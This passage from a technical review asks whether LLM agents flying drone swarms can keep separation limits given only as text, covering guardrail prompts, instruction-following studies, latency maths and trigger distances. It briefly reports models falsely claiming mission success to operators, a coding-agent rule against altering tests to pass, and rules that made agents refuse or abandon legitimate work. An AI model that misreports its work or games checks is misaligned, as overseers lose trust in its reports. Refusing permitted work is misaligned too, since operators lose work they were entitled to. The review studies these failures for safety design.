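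Iannoli does not say whether GPT-5.2's failed surveys ended because the model stopped or because time ran out. The thesis calls a run an "early exit" if it achieves the task without a proper landing. The term suggests that the model stopped too soon, but the definition depends only on the final state, so it would also fit a run that timed out.

Why a run ended matters for judging the guardrail. If the model stopped by itself, either the trigger didn't fire or the program let the run end despite a reminder. If time ran out, the guardrail may have kept the run open as intended, and the model may have wasted the extra turns. The model may also have ordered the drones down, with the last few still descending at scoring. Each case would need a different fix, and only the first would be a fault in the trigger or in the rule for ending a run.

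GPT-5.2 did better at landing in the other missions, although the core prompt and guardrail triggers were the same. At least six of its ten formation runs ended with every drone down, as did all four irrigation runs in which it made the right decision. One possible reason is the wording of the user prompts. The formation prompt has separate sentences for waiting for every drone and then landing them in place, while the survey prompt puts everything into one long sentence. Another possible reason is that the core prompt has an instruction to return drones to their launch point unless the user asks for a landing in place. A survey therefore ends with a longer flight, which gives the model more time to stop early. Iannoli didn't test either explanation.

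Models can stop early even without a guardrail prompt. In their tests of DroneServer, Ramos Silva and Burke sent each model its mission and no further messages, so there was nothing like a guardrail prompt. Of 1,037 scored trials, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. In 34 of the 62, nothing in the server's messages supported the claim. One model reported its mission complete alongside a position reading that put the drone 1,209 m from its launch point.

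A check of the drone's actual state would catch many such false reports, so the Web-of-Drones landing trigger addresses a real problem. But the two studies can't be combined to estimate how much it helps, because DroneServer's trials used one drone at a time and different tools and missions.

### The missing comparison

Running the same model on the same mission with and without guardrail prompts would measure their effect. Iannoli removed the planning tool for comparison but reports no runs without the guardrails. The thesis also doesn't report how often each guardrail fired or what the model did next.

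Iannoli nevertheless concludes that planning tools and runtime safeguards together markedly improve robustness. The results don't support that conclusion for the guardrail prompts, because the thesis gives no failure rates for the earlier version of the system, which didn't have them. The prompts may have rescued dozens of runs that would otherwise have ended with drones in the air, or they may have made no difference. They may even have done harm in some runs, as repeated corrections did in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

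The effect of the helper tools is also unclear. Iannoli writes that the evaluation controlled which models had the tools to assess that effect, but the published results don't compare runs with and without them. Ten runs per configuration would also make a modest effect hard to detect.

The experiments do show that guardrail prompts were not enough to enforce the landing requirement. Some runs ended with drones still armed, even though a guardrail prompt was set to trigger in that case. One such run is enough to show that the requirement wasn't a hard limit, so this conclusion doesn't need a comparison group.

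### Newer models

Iannoli's thesis, defended in March 2026, used six models from 2025. Stronger ones have appeared since, so the success rates are probably out of date. Ramos Silva and Burke tested a more recent mix of eleven models on a single simulated drone. Eight passed at least 90% of the routine missions on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. If the model must also hold a hover for the requested ten seconds, only one reaches 90% on ArduPilot and three do on PX4.

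*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) tests models that take camera images as well as text and make every decision for the drone. Their reliability depended partly on whether they recognised and declared that the drone had arrived, which is the kind of judgement the Web-of-Drones guardrails try to correct. A small, fast model learned to declare arrival after training on synthetic examples, and such training may work better than reminding the model during the flight. When the system controlled several drones, how it divided the work mattered more than which model it used. Every model did better when it acted as a commander and wrote instructions for a separate agent on each drone.

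A newer model might detect the crossing paths in the star formation and assign the drones different altitudes without being told to. But its core prompt would still describe the planner's output as safe, and the Web-of-Drones code would still send every drone wherever the model directed it.

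## How reliably do models keep to limits written in their context?

To keep a minimum separation that exists only as text, a model must predict from positions and speeds when two drones are about to get too close, and it must obey the rule once it recognises that the rule applies. A rule such as "never fly above 50 m" requires little more than obedience, because the model can compare the altitude in its next command with 50 m. "Stay 5 m apart" also requires prediction, because the drones are usually much farther apart than that when there is still time to act.

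For one pair of drones, prediction is a short calculation. Let $r$ be the position of drone 2 relative to drone 1, and $v$ its relative velocity. If both hold their speed and heading and are getting closer, they are closest at time $t^*$, when the distance between them is $d^*$:

$$t^* = -\frac{r \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}, \qquad d^* = \lVert r + t^* v \rVert.$$

Suppose drone 1 flies east at 4 m/s. Drone 2 is 40 m east and 30 m south of it and flies north at 3 m/s. They are 50 m apart, ten times the limit, and they will collide in 10 seconds. Code can repeat this calculation for all 45 pairs in a ten-drone swarm almost instantly. A language model has to write out the arithmetic or estimate the answer without it.

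A model must both spot a conflict and respond to it correctly, so errors in the two abilities combine. A model that spots 95% of conflicts and responds correctly to 95% of those avoids only about 90% of all conflicts. A high obedience score is therefore weak evidence that a model will maintain separation. Most published tests measure only one of the two abilities.

### Limits given before take-off

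The strongest results for written limits come from programs that a model writes before the flight. In *AeroGen*, Astu and Simmhan (2026) gave a model a long prompt and a short mission description, and the model wrote a complete Python program to fly the mission. They call the long prompt "guardrail prompts", but it works like a core prompt because the model reads it once and receives nothing more during the flight.

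Astu and Simmhan removed parts of a prompt that a model uses to write drone programs, and tested each version on five missions. One part of the full prompt is the same for every mission and contains the available functions, coordinate rules, altitude limits and example programs. Three other parts describe the drone (battery, speed limits, sensors), the computers and image-analysis models it can use, and the world (obstacles, permitted corridors, local limits). The missions were delivering packages, filming a field, following a power cable, inspecting radio towers, and finding and tracking a person. The model wrote five programs for each mission, for a total of 25 runs per version of the prompt.

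| Text in the prompt | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part only | 8% | 2–25% |
| Fixed part, drone, world | 24% | 11–43% |
| Fixed part, drone, computing | 60% | 41–77% |
| Fixed part, computing, world | 80% | 61–91% |
| All four parts | 100% | 87–100% |

The rise from 8% to 100% mostly reflects the extra information the model had about its situation rather than greater obedience, since the fixed part already contained flight constraints. Without a list of image-analysis models, for example, it could not reliably choose a suitable one. The description of the world is closer to a safety limit. In the delivery mission, programs failed when the model had no information about obstacles and corridors, and succeeded consistently when it had that information and the description of the drone. So a capable model can plan a route for one drone around obstacles described in its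 prompt.

For the delivery and field missions, a run counted as a success if the drone stayed within 0.2 m of corresponding points on the expected path and kept to its altitude and boundary limits. The other three missions allow many routes, so a run had to meet conditions such as covering the area, stopping safely and breaking no altitude, boundary or obstacle rule. A successful run therefore had no recorded breach of these limits. But a run could also fail without a breach, because the program used the wrong sensor or flew half a metre off its path. Astu and Simmhan don't count breaches separately, so their results don't show how many of the failures with the shortest prompt were dangerous.

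A model that succeeds in 25 out of 25 runs could still have a failure rate of about one in eight, as the interval in the table shows. With the complete prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in every run, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92% and the older o3-mini in 64%. All the tests used a single drone, and none required the model to replan during the flight. Astu and Simmhan write that AeroGen "is not a formal safety controller" and recommend keeping geofences, emergency stops and runtime monitors on real drones.

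When the model writes the program in advance, developers can also run it in a simulator and look for a breach before the drone takes off, as AeroGen allows. With an agent that chooses each command in flight, they have no finished program to test.

When Astu and Simmhan removed all the example programs, every analytical mission failed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had already included example programs in their drone prompt, described in *GSCE*. They argue that a model may forget a constraint while writing code if the constraint appears only as a sentence, so their examples apply each constraint and name it in a comment. Other researchers have instead attached a separate checker, called a safety chip, to the model. Wang and colleagues tested 44 movement tasks in a simulator, such as turning 90 degrees clockwise and then flying 4 m to the drone's left. Rules and examples together worked better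 than the simpler prompts they tested. However, the constraints covered directions and coordinate conversion, not keeping away from other vehicles.

### Text that arrives during a run

A guardrail prompt has to work mid-task, when the context already contains many earlier actions and results. The best evidence that such text can help comes from coding agents.

Dai and Wang (2027), in *AGENTGUARD*, turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 written rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. For example, when a test exposes a bug, the agent should fix the program and must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task is to correct the test. Before using a tool, the agent identifies the kind of work involved and loads only the relevant rules into its context as text, which does not block any action.

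Dai and Wang then tested the rules on 100 tasks that had not been used to write them. Each task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Outcome (300 runs each) | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
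| All legitimate work finished | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |

This is a large improvement for a little extra text, which added 2.5% to the cost of a run. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules. Knowing this may have influenced their judgements, but is unlikely to explain a difference of 42 percentage points. The traps also make the failure rates higher than they would be in ordinary use.

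For a hard limit, what matters most is that 80 of the 300 runs still contained an abnormal action. Refusals also matter, because a drone agent that gives up may leave aircraft hovering. The rise in refusals was too large to attribute to chance, although the fall in finished work could have been chance.

Dai and Wang kept a rule only if the agent could observe its condition before acting and had a clear alternative. The Web-of-Drones guardrail that requires checking a drone's position before reporting its arrival would meet that standard. A rule to keep drones apart would meet it only if the system first predicted that two paths would meet.

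Ordinary code could do that and inject the conclusion into the model's context. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures how much this helps. The agent in the study manages a purchasing project in a 44-turn conversation. It must carry out each step once, after the steps it depends on, while the user sometimes mentions steps that are already finished, blocked or cancelled. The whole conversation counts as a failure if the agent makes one mistake.

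With only the transcript to rely on, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of conversations. In the same conversations, adding an accurate checklist on every turn raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction on every turn, such as a note that the requested step was already done, raised it to 84%. A gate that also refused forbidden steps raised it to 98%. The instruction worked better than the checklist because the model didn't have to infer what the list implied. A drone designer could apply this by injecting "Drones 4 and 7 will pass within 2 m, so hold drone 7" instead of a table of ten positions.

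On turns designed to tempt the agent into a mistake, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B followed 85.4% of such instructions and Qwen3-235B followed 94.8%, or 97.0% when allowed to reason before each reply. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them in a smaller test of 32 conversations per set-up. A model that follows 97% of instructions has about a 54% chance of following 20 in a row, if its errors are independent.

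With reasoning switched on, success rates did not differ significantly between instructions alone and the gate. Some of the gap without reasoning came from the scoring, which counted a step as carried out if the agent quoted the step's code while refusing to do it. With more lenient scoring, the difference between instructions and the gate was no longer significant for Qwen3-235B. So for some kinds of task, a strong model given the right instruction at the right time may do almost as well as one behind a gate.

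Both methods also depend on the code being correct. Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, and the component that matched requests to steps then picked the intended step about 98% of the time, down from 100%. This small drop in accuracy reduced success from 92% to 58% with instructions and from 100% to 78% with the gate. A model that reliably follows instructions will also follow wrong ones, so a separation warning based on an old position could send a drone the wrong way.

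### Many rules and long contexts

Models get worse at following all the instructions in a prompt as the number of instructions grows. A core prompt contains many at once, whereas AgentGuard loads only the rules for the current kind of work, and Zhang and colleagues injected one instruction per turn.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules at a time and checked every reply with code. With eight rules, a success rate of about 41% on individual rules went with a rate of only 5.7% on all eight together. If the failures were independent, that second figure would be

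$$0.41^8 \approx 0.0008,$$

or 0.08%. The real figure is about 70 times higher, so failures must cluster, with some replies breaking many rules and others breaking none. Multiplying the rates for single rules can therefore be too pessimistic. Even so, the strongest model met all its rules less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same pattern, with accuracy on the whole set of instructions falling steadily while accuracy on each one holds up better.

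The number of rules a model can handle depends on how hard they are. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop in performance in nearly all the models it tested once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. A 2025 study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, summarised in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), tested 20 models with up to 500 rules of one easy kind, each requiring a certain keyword. The strongest stayed steady at first and then declined more sharply. A designer can't use any of these studies to set a safe number of flight rules.

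Rules can also conflict with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5-mini had eight instructions about how to write its answer. It followed the instruction to use JSON, a format for structured data, which made it impossible to follow four of the others. The Web-of-Drones core prompt has a similar conflict between its instructions to command drones in bulk and to move them separately through a shared area. A model that commands them in bulk on a crowded flight may break the second instruction without any sign of an error.

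A rule's position also affects how often models follow it, which could favour guardrail prompts because they enter near the end of the context. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, the Claude and Gemini models tested followed later items in a list more often than earlier ones. But the effect was erratic, with very high compliance for the nineteenth item and an abrupt fall at the twentieth. The paper compared positions within a single list, so the pattern may not hold across a long run of tool calls.

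Long sessions seem to affect prohibitions most. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models gradually stop following rules against doing something but continue to follow rules that require an action. The paper's main explanation is that newer text weakens the effect of earlier rules, and by turn 25 a rule from turn 2 has 23 turns of newer text after it. Required actions may also persist because each one stays in the context as an example that encourages the next, while avoiding an action leaves no example. The paper could not separate the two effects.

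A designer could turn the prohibition "Do not come within 5 m of another drone" into an action, such as "before each move, list the drones whose paths cross this one". The model might follow this instruction for longer, but the list would be only as accurate as the model's predictions of the drones' paths. Another option is to repeat the prohibition just before it matters, as AgentGuard does. Dai and Wang cite evidence that prohibitions work better than positive guidance for coding agents. This is compatible with the decay in compliance if prohibitions work well while they are recent.

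A model can state a limit correctly and still break it in its next output, so asking it to repeat the limit is not a good test of whether it will comply. For this reason, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measures recall and compliance separately. Anyone who can add text to the context can also try to make the model ignore the limit.

Most tests with many rules cover the wording or format of a reply, which code can easily check. They are therefore weak evidence for any particular failure rate in flight. AeroGen's prompt was also long and had many constraints, yet the best models succeeded in every run. One likely reason is that much of its text was information the model could use, such as available functions and the positions of obstacles. The benchmark rules, by contrast, are all extra demands on the same reply.

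### Stricter prompts for air traffic control

Air traffic control is a more realistic test of long, strict prompts. For *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio conversation from a light aircraft's flight around San Francisco Bay. Nine models then answered 36 messages from the pilot, in order, as the controller.

The team wrote five prompts. The first does little more than assign the role of controller. The second adds the airport, runway and local frequencies, and the third adds priorities, with safety first and separation second. The fourth has strict rules, a list of permitted frequencies and examples of common mistakes. The fifth adds a script of pilot messages and required replies. After a pilot reviewed the models' errors under the first three prompts, the team turned those errors into rules for the last two,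 much as Iannoli and colleagues did with their guardrail prompts.

The main score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words and word order in the model's reply match the real controller's. The models had a transcript of another flight as an example.

| Prompt | Model's own replies in the context | Real controller's replies in the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Role | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 2. Local details | 0.243 | 0.230 |
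| 3. Priorities | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| 4. Strict rules | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| 5. Full script | 0.159 | 0.224 |

Stricter prompts did not help, and the full script in the fifth prompt made the replies much worse. Most of that prompt's disadvantage disappeared when Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced each model's earlier replies with the real controller's (right-hand column), which suggests that the models' own earlier replies caused much of the problem. Under the fifth prompt, the models often answered "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. Each "Roger" stayed in the context and made another more likely. In one conversation, a model gave this answer three times in a row and did not end the radar service or hand the aircraft over to the next airport.

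The wording of the script may have caused part of this. It requires a bare "Roger" after more than a dozen kinds of pilot message, but forbids one when the pilot needs an instruction. A model that applied the script slightly too broadly would fall into the same loop. The fourth prompt was also strict, and its scores fell much less. The experiment is therefore better evidence against long scripts with overlapping rules than against strict rules in general.

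When the history contained the real controller's messages, which included wind and air-pressure readings, the models began to add readings that they had made up. Four of the five prompts forbid inventing weather. The reported scores combine all five prompts, so it is unclear how often a model broke that rule, but the result suggests that examples in the context can weaken a written prohibition.

The study did not measure separation, and no aircraft moved in response to the models' messages. A correct reply could also score badly because it used different words. To allow for this, another model graded a selection of the closest matches. It gave them about 4.1 out of 5 for the use of callsigns but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who checked 180 of these replies gave higher scores but also rated correctness lowest. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that much of the missing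 information, such as live traffic and flight paths, cannot come from the wording of a prompt.

### Recalled limits in an emergency

Models also behave inconsistently even when they have the relevant knowledge. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as copilots in simulated emergencies on two types of light aircraft. A notional captain flies the aircraft while the model reads instruments and sets switches. The 73 tasks include engine failures, fires and electrical faults, and come with 259 safety constraints from the aircraft handbooks, such as not restoring electrical power until a fire is out. As with minimum separation, a violation still counts if it is corrected afterwards.

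Neither the handbook's emergency procedures nor the limits were in the context, so the models had to recall them. The benchmark therefore shows how often models break limits they have to remember, not how well they obey limits they can read. Each model attempted every task three times, and 296 of the 2,628 runs, or 11%, contained at least one safety violation. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 22.8% for Nex-N2-Pro.

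Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a constraint in one of its 219 runs, but it completed only 59% of the tasks safely and in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of safe, complete runs, at 73%, and broke a constraint in 2.7%. A model can therefore have a low violation rate and still leave many tasks unfinished, as some models with low collision counts did in Iannoli's formation mission.

Yuan and colleagues also compared repeated attempts at the same task. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it carried out that step in another attempt 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Many of the failures therefore came from using knowledge inconsistently, not from lacking it. Adding the handbook to the prompt would help a model that doesn't know a step, but it might do less for one that knows the step and sometimes skips it.

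The prompt included an instruction to finish only after completing every applicable step and not to treat normal readings as proof that the procedure was complete. Even so, two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical outcome but left other requirements unmet. Some of these models may have disobeyed the instruction, while others may not have recognized that any steps remained.

Accurate readings did not always help. In one run, Qwen3.7 Max read an active electrical-fire warning and ended the task on the next turn. It also dismissed such a warning as left over from a fire that was already out. A drone agent could similarly misinterpret a correct distance reading, for example by assuming that data showing a closing gap was old.

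### Predicting a conflict

Some models can plan traffic without conflicts when they have time to work on it. In *AirTrafficGen* (2025), models had to write air traffic scenarios in which no two aircraft interacted, with ten scenarios at each of five lengths. Random scenarios averaged between 1.2 and 1.8 interacting pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced one interacting pair in all fifty of its scenarios. Qwen3 8B averaged between 1.0 and 1.7 pairs per scenario, not much better than chance. A model of the same family and size had the most collisions in Iannoli's formation mission.

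The task gets harder with more aircraft. The paper shows Gemini 2.5 Pro attempting a scenario with 30 aircraft twice, succeeding once and failing once. A planner can check such a scenario and discard it if it contains a conflict, but in flight the model has to notice the conflict while the aircraft are moving. *PilotBench* (2026) uses real flight data to test whether models can predict an aircraft's path and attitude while following safety constraints. According to Yuan and colleagues, the models did worse in phases of flight with a lot of manoeuvring, which is when a warning would matter most.

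In 2024, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun built language model agents to control simulated traffic. The agents could call functions in the simulator, learn from experience and resolve conflicts without human help. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, list recurring problems in this line of work, including sensitivity to prompt wording, invented information and slow replies. They changed the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task.

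In one study, Qwen-Math-7B controlled the speed of small delivery drones on routes that cross or merge. At each step, it read a description of one drone and the two nearest drones ahead of it, then chose to accelerate, hold speed or slow down. A set of if-then rules supplied the correct answers for about 38,000 training situations. On new situations, the original model chose the right action 27% of the time, slightly less than the 33% expected from choosing at random. After training on the rules' answers, it was right 88% of the time. A second method, which rewarded the model for good actions instead of simply training it to copy them, reached 53%.

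Sharifi and colleagues then let each version control ten drones in simulated traffic, while the if-then rules controlled the rest. They ran ten episodes in each of three traffic layouts and counted near mid-air collisions.

| Layout | Original model | Trained on the rules' answers | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 per episode | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| B | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

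Training on the rules' answers cut near collisions by 71% in layout A, 44% in B and 53% in C. The share of model-controlled drones that finished without a near collision rose from 12% to 77% in A, from 20% to 62% in B and from 5% to 52% in C. These improvements are much larger than any from rewording prompts in the air traffic control study, although the two studies measured different things. Even the best version still averaged one near collision per episode.

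Some of those near collisions may not have been the model's fault. In layouts B and C, slightly more than half involved a drone that the if-then rules controlled. Also, the model could change only a drone's speed, so it couldn't make the drone climb or turn to avoid a conflict.

The test was also easier than a swarm agent's task because code had already picked out the two nearest drones ahead, calculated their distances and labelled them in words such as "very safe". The model did not have to search 45 pairs for a conflict or work out the geometry from raw coordinates. Code that can prepare such a description can also apply the if-then rules without a language model. Sharifi and colleagues did not test traffic in which the rules controlled every drone, and they leave comparisons with established rule-based methods to future work.

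## Can injected text act before two vehicles get too close?

None of the Web-of-Drones triggers measures distance, but adding one that does would take little code. The agent program could inject "Drones 4 and 7 are about to collide, stop both" whenever a pair got too close. Even if the model always obeyed this prompt correctly, the two drones would still be flying towards each other while the warning was on its way.

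### From a conflict to a changed course

The first delay is the age of the position data. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes a hobby project with a small drone that reports its state ten times a second. DroneServer checks the vehicle only about every two seconds during missions it manages. Code can then compare the distances almost instantly.

The warning then has to wait for the model, because new text can enter the context only between turns. A warning that is ready just after a turn starts waits for nearly the whole turn, unless the program cancels the turn and starts again. A running tool can delay the warning longer. For example, if the agent program can't interrupt the Web-of-Drones tool "wait until arrived", a warning about a collision during the flight reaches the model after the flight is over.

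Next, the model reads the warning and writes a tool call, and the command crosses the gateway and the radio link. The autopilot tilts the drone and starts to brake only after the command arrives.

For a rough total, suppose the positions are 0.5 s old, the current turn has 2.5 s left, the next turn takes 3 s, and the command needs 0.5 s to arrive and take effect. The drones then fly for 6.5 s before either slows down.

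### The trigger distance

Two drones meet head-on, each at speed $v$, so the gap between them shrinks at $2v$. During a total delay $\tau$ it shrinks by $2v\tau$. Each drone then brakes at a constant rate $a$ and needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which makes $v^2/a$ for the pair. To leave the minimum separation $d_{\min}$ between them, the trigger must fire at a distance of at least

$$D = d_{\min} + 2v\tau + \frac{v^2}{a}.$$

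Take $v = 5$ m/s, $a = 2.5$ m/s² and $d_{\min} = 5$ m. With the 6.5 s delay,

$$D = 5 + 65 + 10 = 80 \text{ m}.$$

An onboard check with a delay of 0.05 s needs only $5 + 0.5 + 10 = 15.5$ m. Both figures apply only if the two drones brake at the same time. If the model stops them in separate turns of 3 s, the second drone flies another 15 m before braking.

The drones in Iannoli and colleagues' star formation are 5 m apart, so a trigger set at either 80 m or 15.5 m would fire constantly. Even in the 400 by 300 m survey area, ten drones at random positions would average about six pairs within 80 m of each other at any moment, and 0.3 pairs within 15.5 m. Most of those warnings would be false alarms, and Zhao and colleagues' tests of AgentTether suggest that repeated warnings can stop an agent from acting at all.

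A better trigger takes the closing speed $c$ into account, since two drones flying side by side are in no danger. For a pair approaching head-on, with both braking,

$$D = d_{\min} + c\tau + \frac{c^2}{4a}.$$

This also gives a speed limit. Suppose two drones are 5 m apart and must never come within 1 m, the Web-of-Drones threshold for a collision. With a delay of 6.5 s, they can safely approach each other at no more than 0.6 m/s, or 0.3 m/s each, so a swarm that relied on guardrail prompts at this spacing would have to fly very slowly. With a delay of 0.05 s, they can fly at 3 m/s each.

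### Collisions between two readings

A slow trigger can also miss the event completely. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, two drones on a direct collision course are within 1 m of each other for 2 m of relative travel, which takes 0.2 s. If the program reads positions every $T$ seconds, and $T$ is longer than that, the chance that a reading falls inside this window is

$$\frac{0.2}{T}.$$

If two drones fly directly at each other with a relative speed of 10 m/s and readings are two seconds apart, the chance that a reading falls while they are within 1 m of each other is 10%. If their centres pass 0.8 m apart, they spend only 0.12 s within that distance, and the chance drops to 6%. A 5 m limit is easier to monitor because a direct pass breaks it for a full second, but readings every two seconds would still miss half of such passes.

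Polling by the model itself is worse because the interval is at least one turn. The model may also read different drones' positions in different turns. If the readings are 3 s apart, a drone flying at 5 m/s moves 15 m between them, so the model may calculate the distance between positions that the drones never held at the same time.

Ten readings a second would be enough to catch every direct pass in this example. The program can also predict the conflict with the closest-approach calculation from the previous section. It then doesn't need a reading inside the 0.2 s window, but it still needs one early enough to act on. The polling interval adds to the delay, so reading every two seconds can increase the trigger distance by as much as 20 m. The prediction also assumes that both drones hold their course. If one turns just after a reading, it can fly for almost two seconds before the next reading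 shows the turn.

### Measured delays

The 6.5 s was an assumption, but several groups have timed the slowest step, the model's reply. Ramos Silva and Burke timed hosted models that controlled drones through DroneServer. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, timed both hosted models and small ones running on a Jetson Orin NX, a computer light enough for a drone to carry. Gorpynich timed Claude choosing moves from camera images.

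The last column below gives the trigger distance for the same two drones if these were the only delays.

| Model | Delay | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, one turn (Ramos Silva and Burke) | 0.6–3.1 s (medians) | 21–46 m |
| Hosted, short structured reply (Cai and colleagues) | 1.6–2.8 s (averages) | 31–43 m |
| Hosted, slowest replies (Cai and colleagues) | Over 4.7 s | Over 62 m |
| Claude, from picture to decision (Gorpynich) | 6.2 s | 77 m |
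| Onboard, 0.5 billion parameters (Cai and colleagues) | 0.8 s | 23 m |
| Onboard, 8 billion parameters (Cai and colleagues) | Over 3.3 s | Over 48 m |
| Onboard, small models that read images (Cai and colleagues) | 2.8–7.6 s | 43–91 m |

Running a model on the drone can be slower than using a hosted one. The 8-billion-parameter model took longer on the drone's Jetson computer than the hosted models did on average, because the Jetson is much less powerful than the hardware in a data centre.

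Most of these figures probably understate how long a model would need to resolve a conflict. DroneServer's turn times come from a mission in which the model mostly checked the drone's status while it hovered, and the replies in Cai and colleagues' tests were only a few words of structured data. A model that has to work out which of ten drones should stop, climb or wait would write more, especially if it reasons before answering.

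In Ramos Silva and Burke's real flights, the autopilot disarmed the motors after landing 1.3 to 5.0 s before the model sent its own command to do so. Models were also bad at timing. When asked to hover for about ten seconds in simulation, they held for 1.1 to 26.7 s, and only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of the target. A model can let time pass only by making another call, so a plan such as "let drone 4 through, then send drone 7 five seconds later" is unreliable unless code times the delay.

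For a hard limit, $\tau$ has to be the longest possible delay, not the median. The time a model turn can take has no upper bound, so no trigger distance is always large enough. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that safe stopping and emergency shutdown should not depend on the model.

A designer could instead give the model a deadline. The program might inject the warning, wait 3 s for a usable command, and stop both drones itself if none arrives. This is sensible because the model may find something better than an abrupt stop. But the program must inject the warning early enough to allow for both the 3 s wait and the braking, and the code rather than the warning guarantees the separation.

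Conventional guidance software uses much shorter deadlines. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), a simulation study of one such system, limits the age of the vehicle's state to 0.3 s and keeps a command valid for 0.5 s. Even at the fastest median in the table, a model's reply would be based on a state twice as old as that limit allows.

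### Faster models

Faster inference would reduce the delay but not eliminate it. In the 6.5 s example, a model that responded instantly would remove both the wait for the current turn and the turn after it, cutting the delay to 1 s and the trigger distance from 80 m to 25 m. The remaining second comes from the age of the position data and the time the command takes to reach the drone, neither of which depends on the model.

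The radio link can be much slower than that. Cai and colleagues calculate that one small picture takes about 8 s to send over a 100 kbit/s field radio. A distance trigger would avoid most of this delay because a list of ten positions is far smaller than a picture, but it would still need a working connection. In *SatNav* (2026), unstable connections between the drone, its controller and a workstation caused some real flights to fail.

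Braking doesn't get shorter either, and braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 15 m/s, the two drones in the example need 90 m to stop. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) tests a learned flight policy designed to produce its actions in one step, but still lists latency as a limitation because high-speed flight leaves less time to react.

The effect of a few seconds' delay also depends on how far away the drone can detect other traffic. According to *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026), a small drone can reliably detect and track some aircraft only when they are less than a kilometre away, which leaves only seconds to decide. For example, an aircraft 600 m away with a closing speed of 60 m/s is 10 s from a collision. A 6.5 s delay would leave the drone 3.5 s to get out of the way, and the other aircraft may not slow down or turn.

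Some specialised models are already fast enough for the head-on example. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into waypoints, producing a new set ten times a second on a Jetson Orin NX. If its total delay were 0.1 s, the trigger distance would be 16 m, only half a metre more than for the onboard check. Slow inference therefore doesn't permanently rule out using models for collision avoidance.

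The model is still far less reliable than a hard limit requires. It collided in 31 of 1,100 simulated flights, or 2.8%, and succeeded in 160 of 300 real ones. Most of the real failures were navigation errors, such as flying to the wrong building. Liu and colleagues tested the model on navigation and questions about images, but not on warnings about other drones, so their results don't show whether injected text would make such a model keep its distance.

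Using a smaller general language model for speed can also worsen its judgement. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, a drone had to land near a moving person without entering a 1 m buffer around them. The planner alone succeeded in 34% of trials. Adding advice from a 0.5-billion-parameter model lowered this to 6%, because the model invented or garbled its answers. When the same model was given relevant safety notes and limited to a fixed reply format, success rose to 96%. So a small model can be useful if the code around it supplies the facts and restricts its output.

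Designers who want to run a larger model on the drone itself may have to wait. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier models are at least one to three years from fitting onboard most drones. That estimate covers only whether a drone could carry such a model, and the model's speed and performance in flight would need separate progress.

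### Where there is already enough time

Slow ground vehicles often leave enough time for a model to respond. With the full 6.5 s delay, the trigger distance is 8 m for two warehouse robots that approach each other at 0.5 m/s each, brake at 0.5 m/s² and must stay 1 m apart. If the robots can detect each other at that distance, a guardrail prompt could arrive in time.

Boats are slow too, but they brake poorly. Suppose two small surface vessels head toward each other at 1.5 m/s each, slow down at 0.05 m/s² and must stay 20 m apart. They must start reacting when they are about 85 m apart with the 6.5 s delay, or 65 m with the 0.05 s one. They use most of that distance to stop, so replacing the model with faster code helps much less than it does for drones. A stalled network connection could still use up the margin in either case, so a slow vehicle needs a backup as well.

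Planning before departure removes the time pressure, because the vehicles aren't yet moving toward each other while the model runs. Cai and colleagues do this for a drone that flies among people and cars. Their model sets the clearance for each kind of object in advance, and the program stores these values. In 20 simulated urban flights, every object belonged to a stored category, so the system never had to query the model in the air. The drone averaged 0.45 collisions per flight, compared with 1.35 for a planner that treated all obstacles alike.

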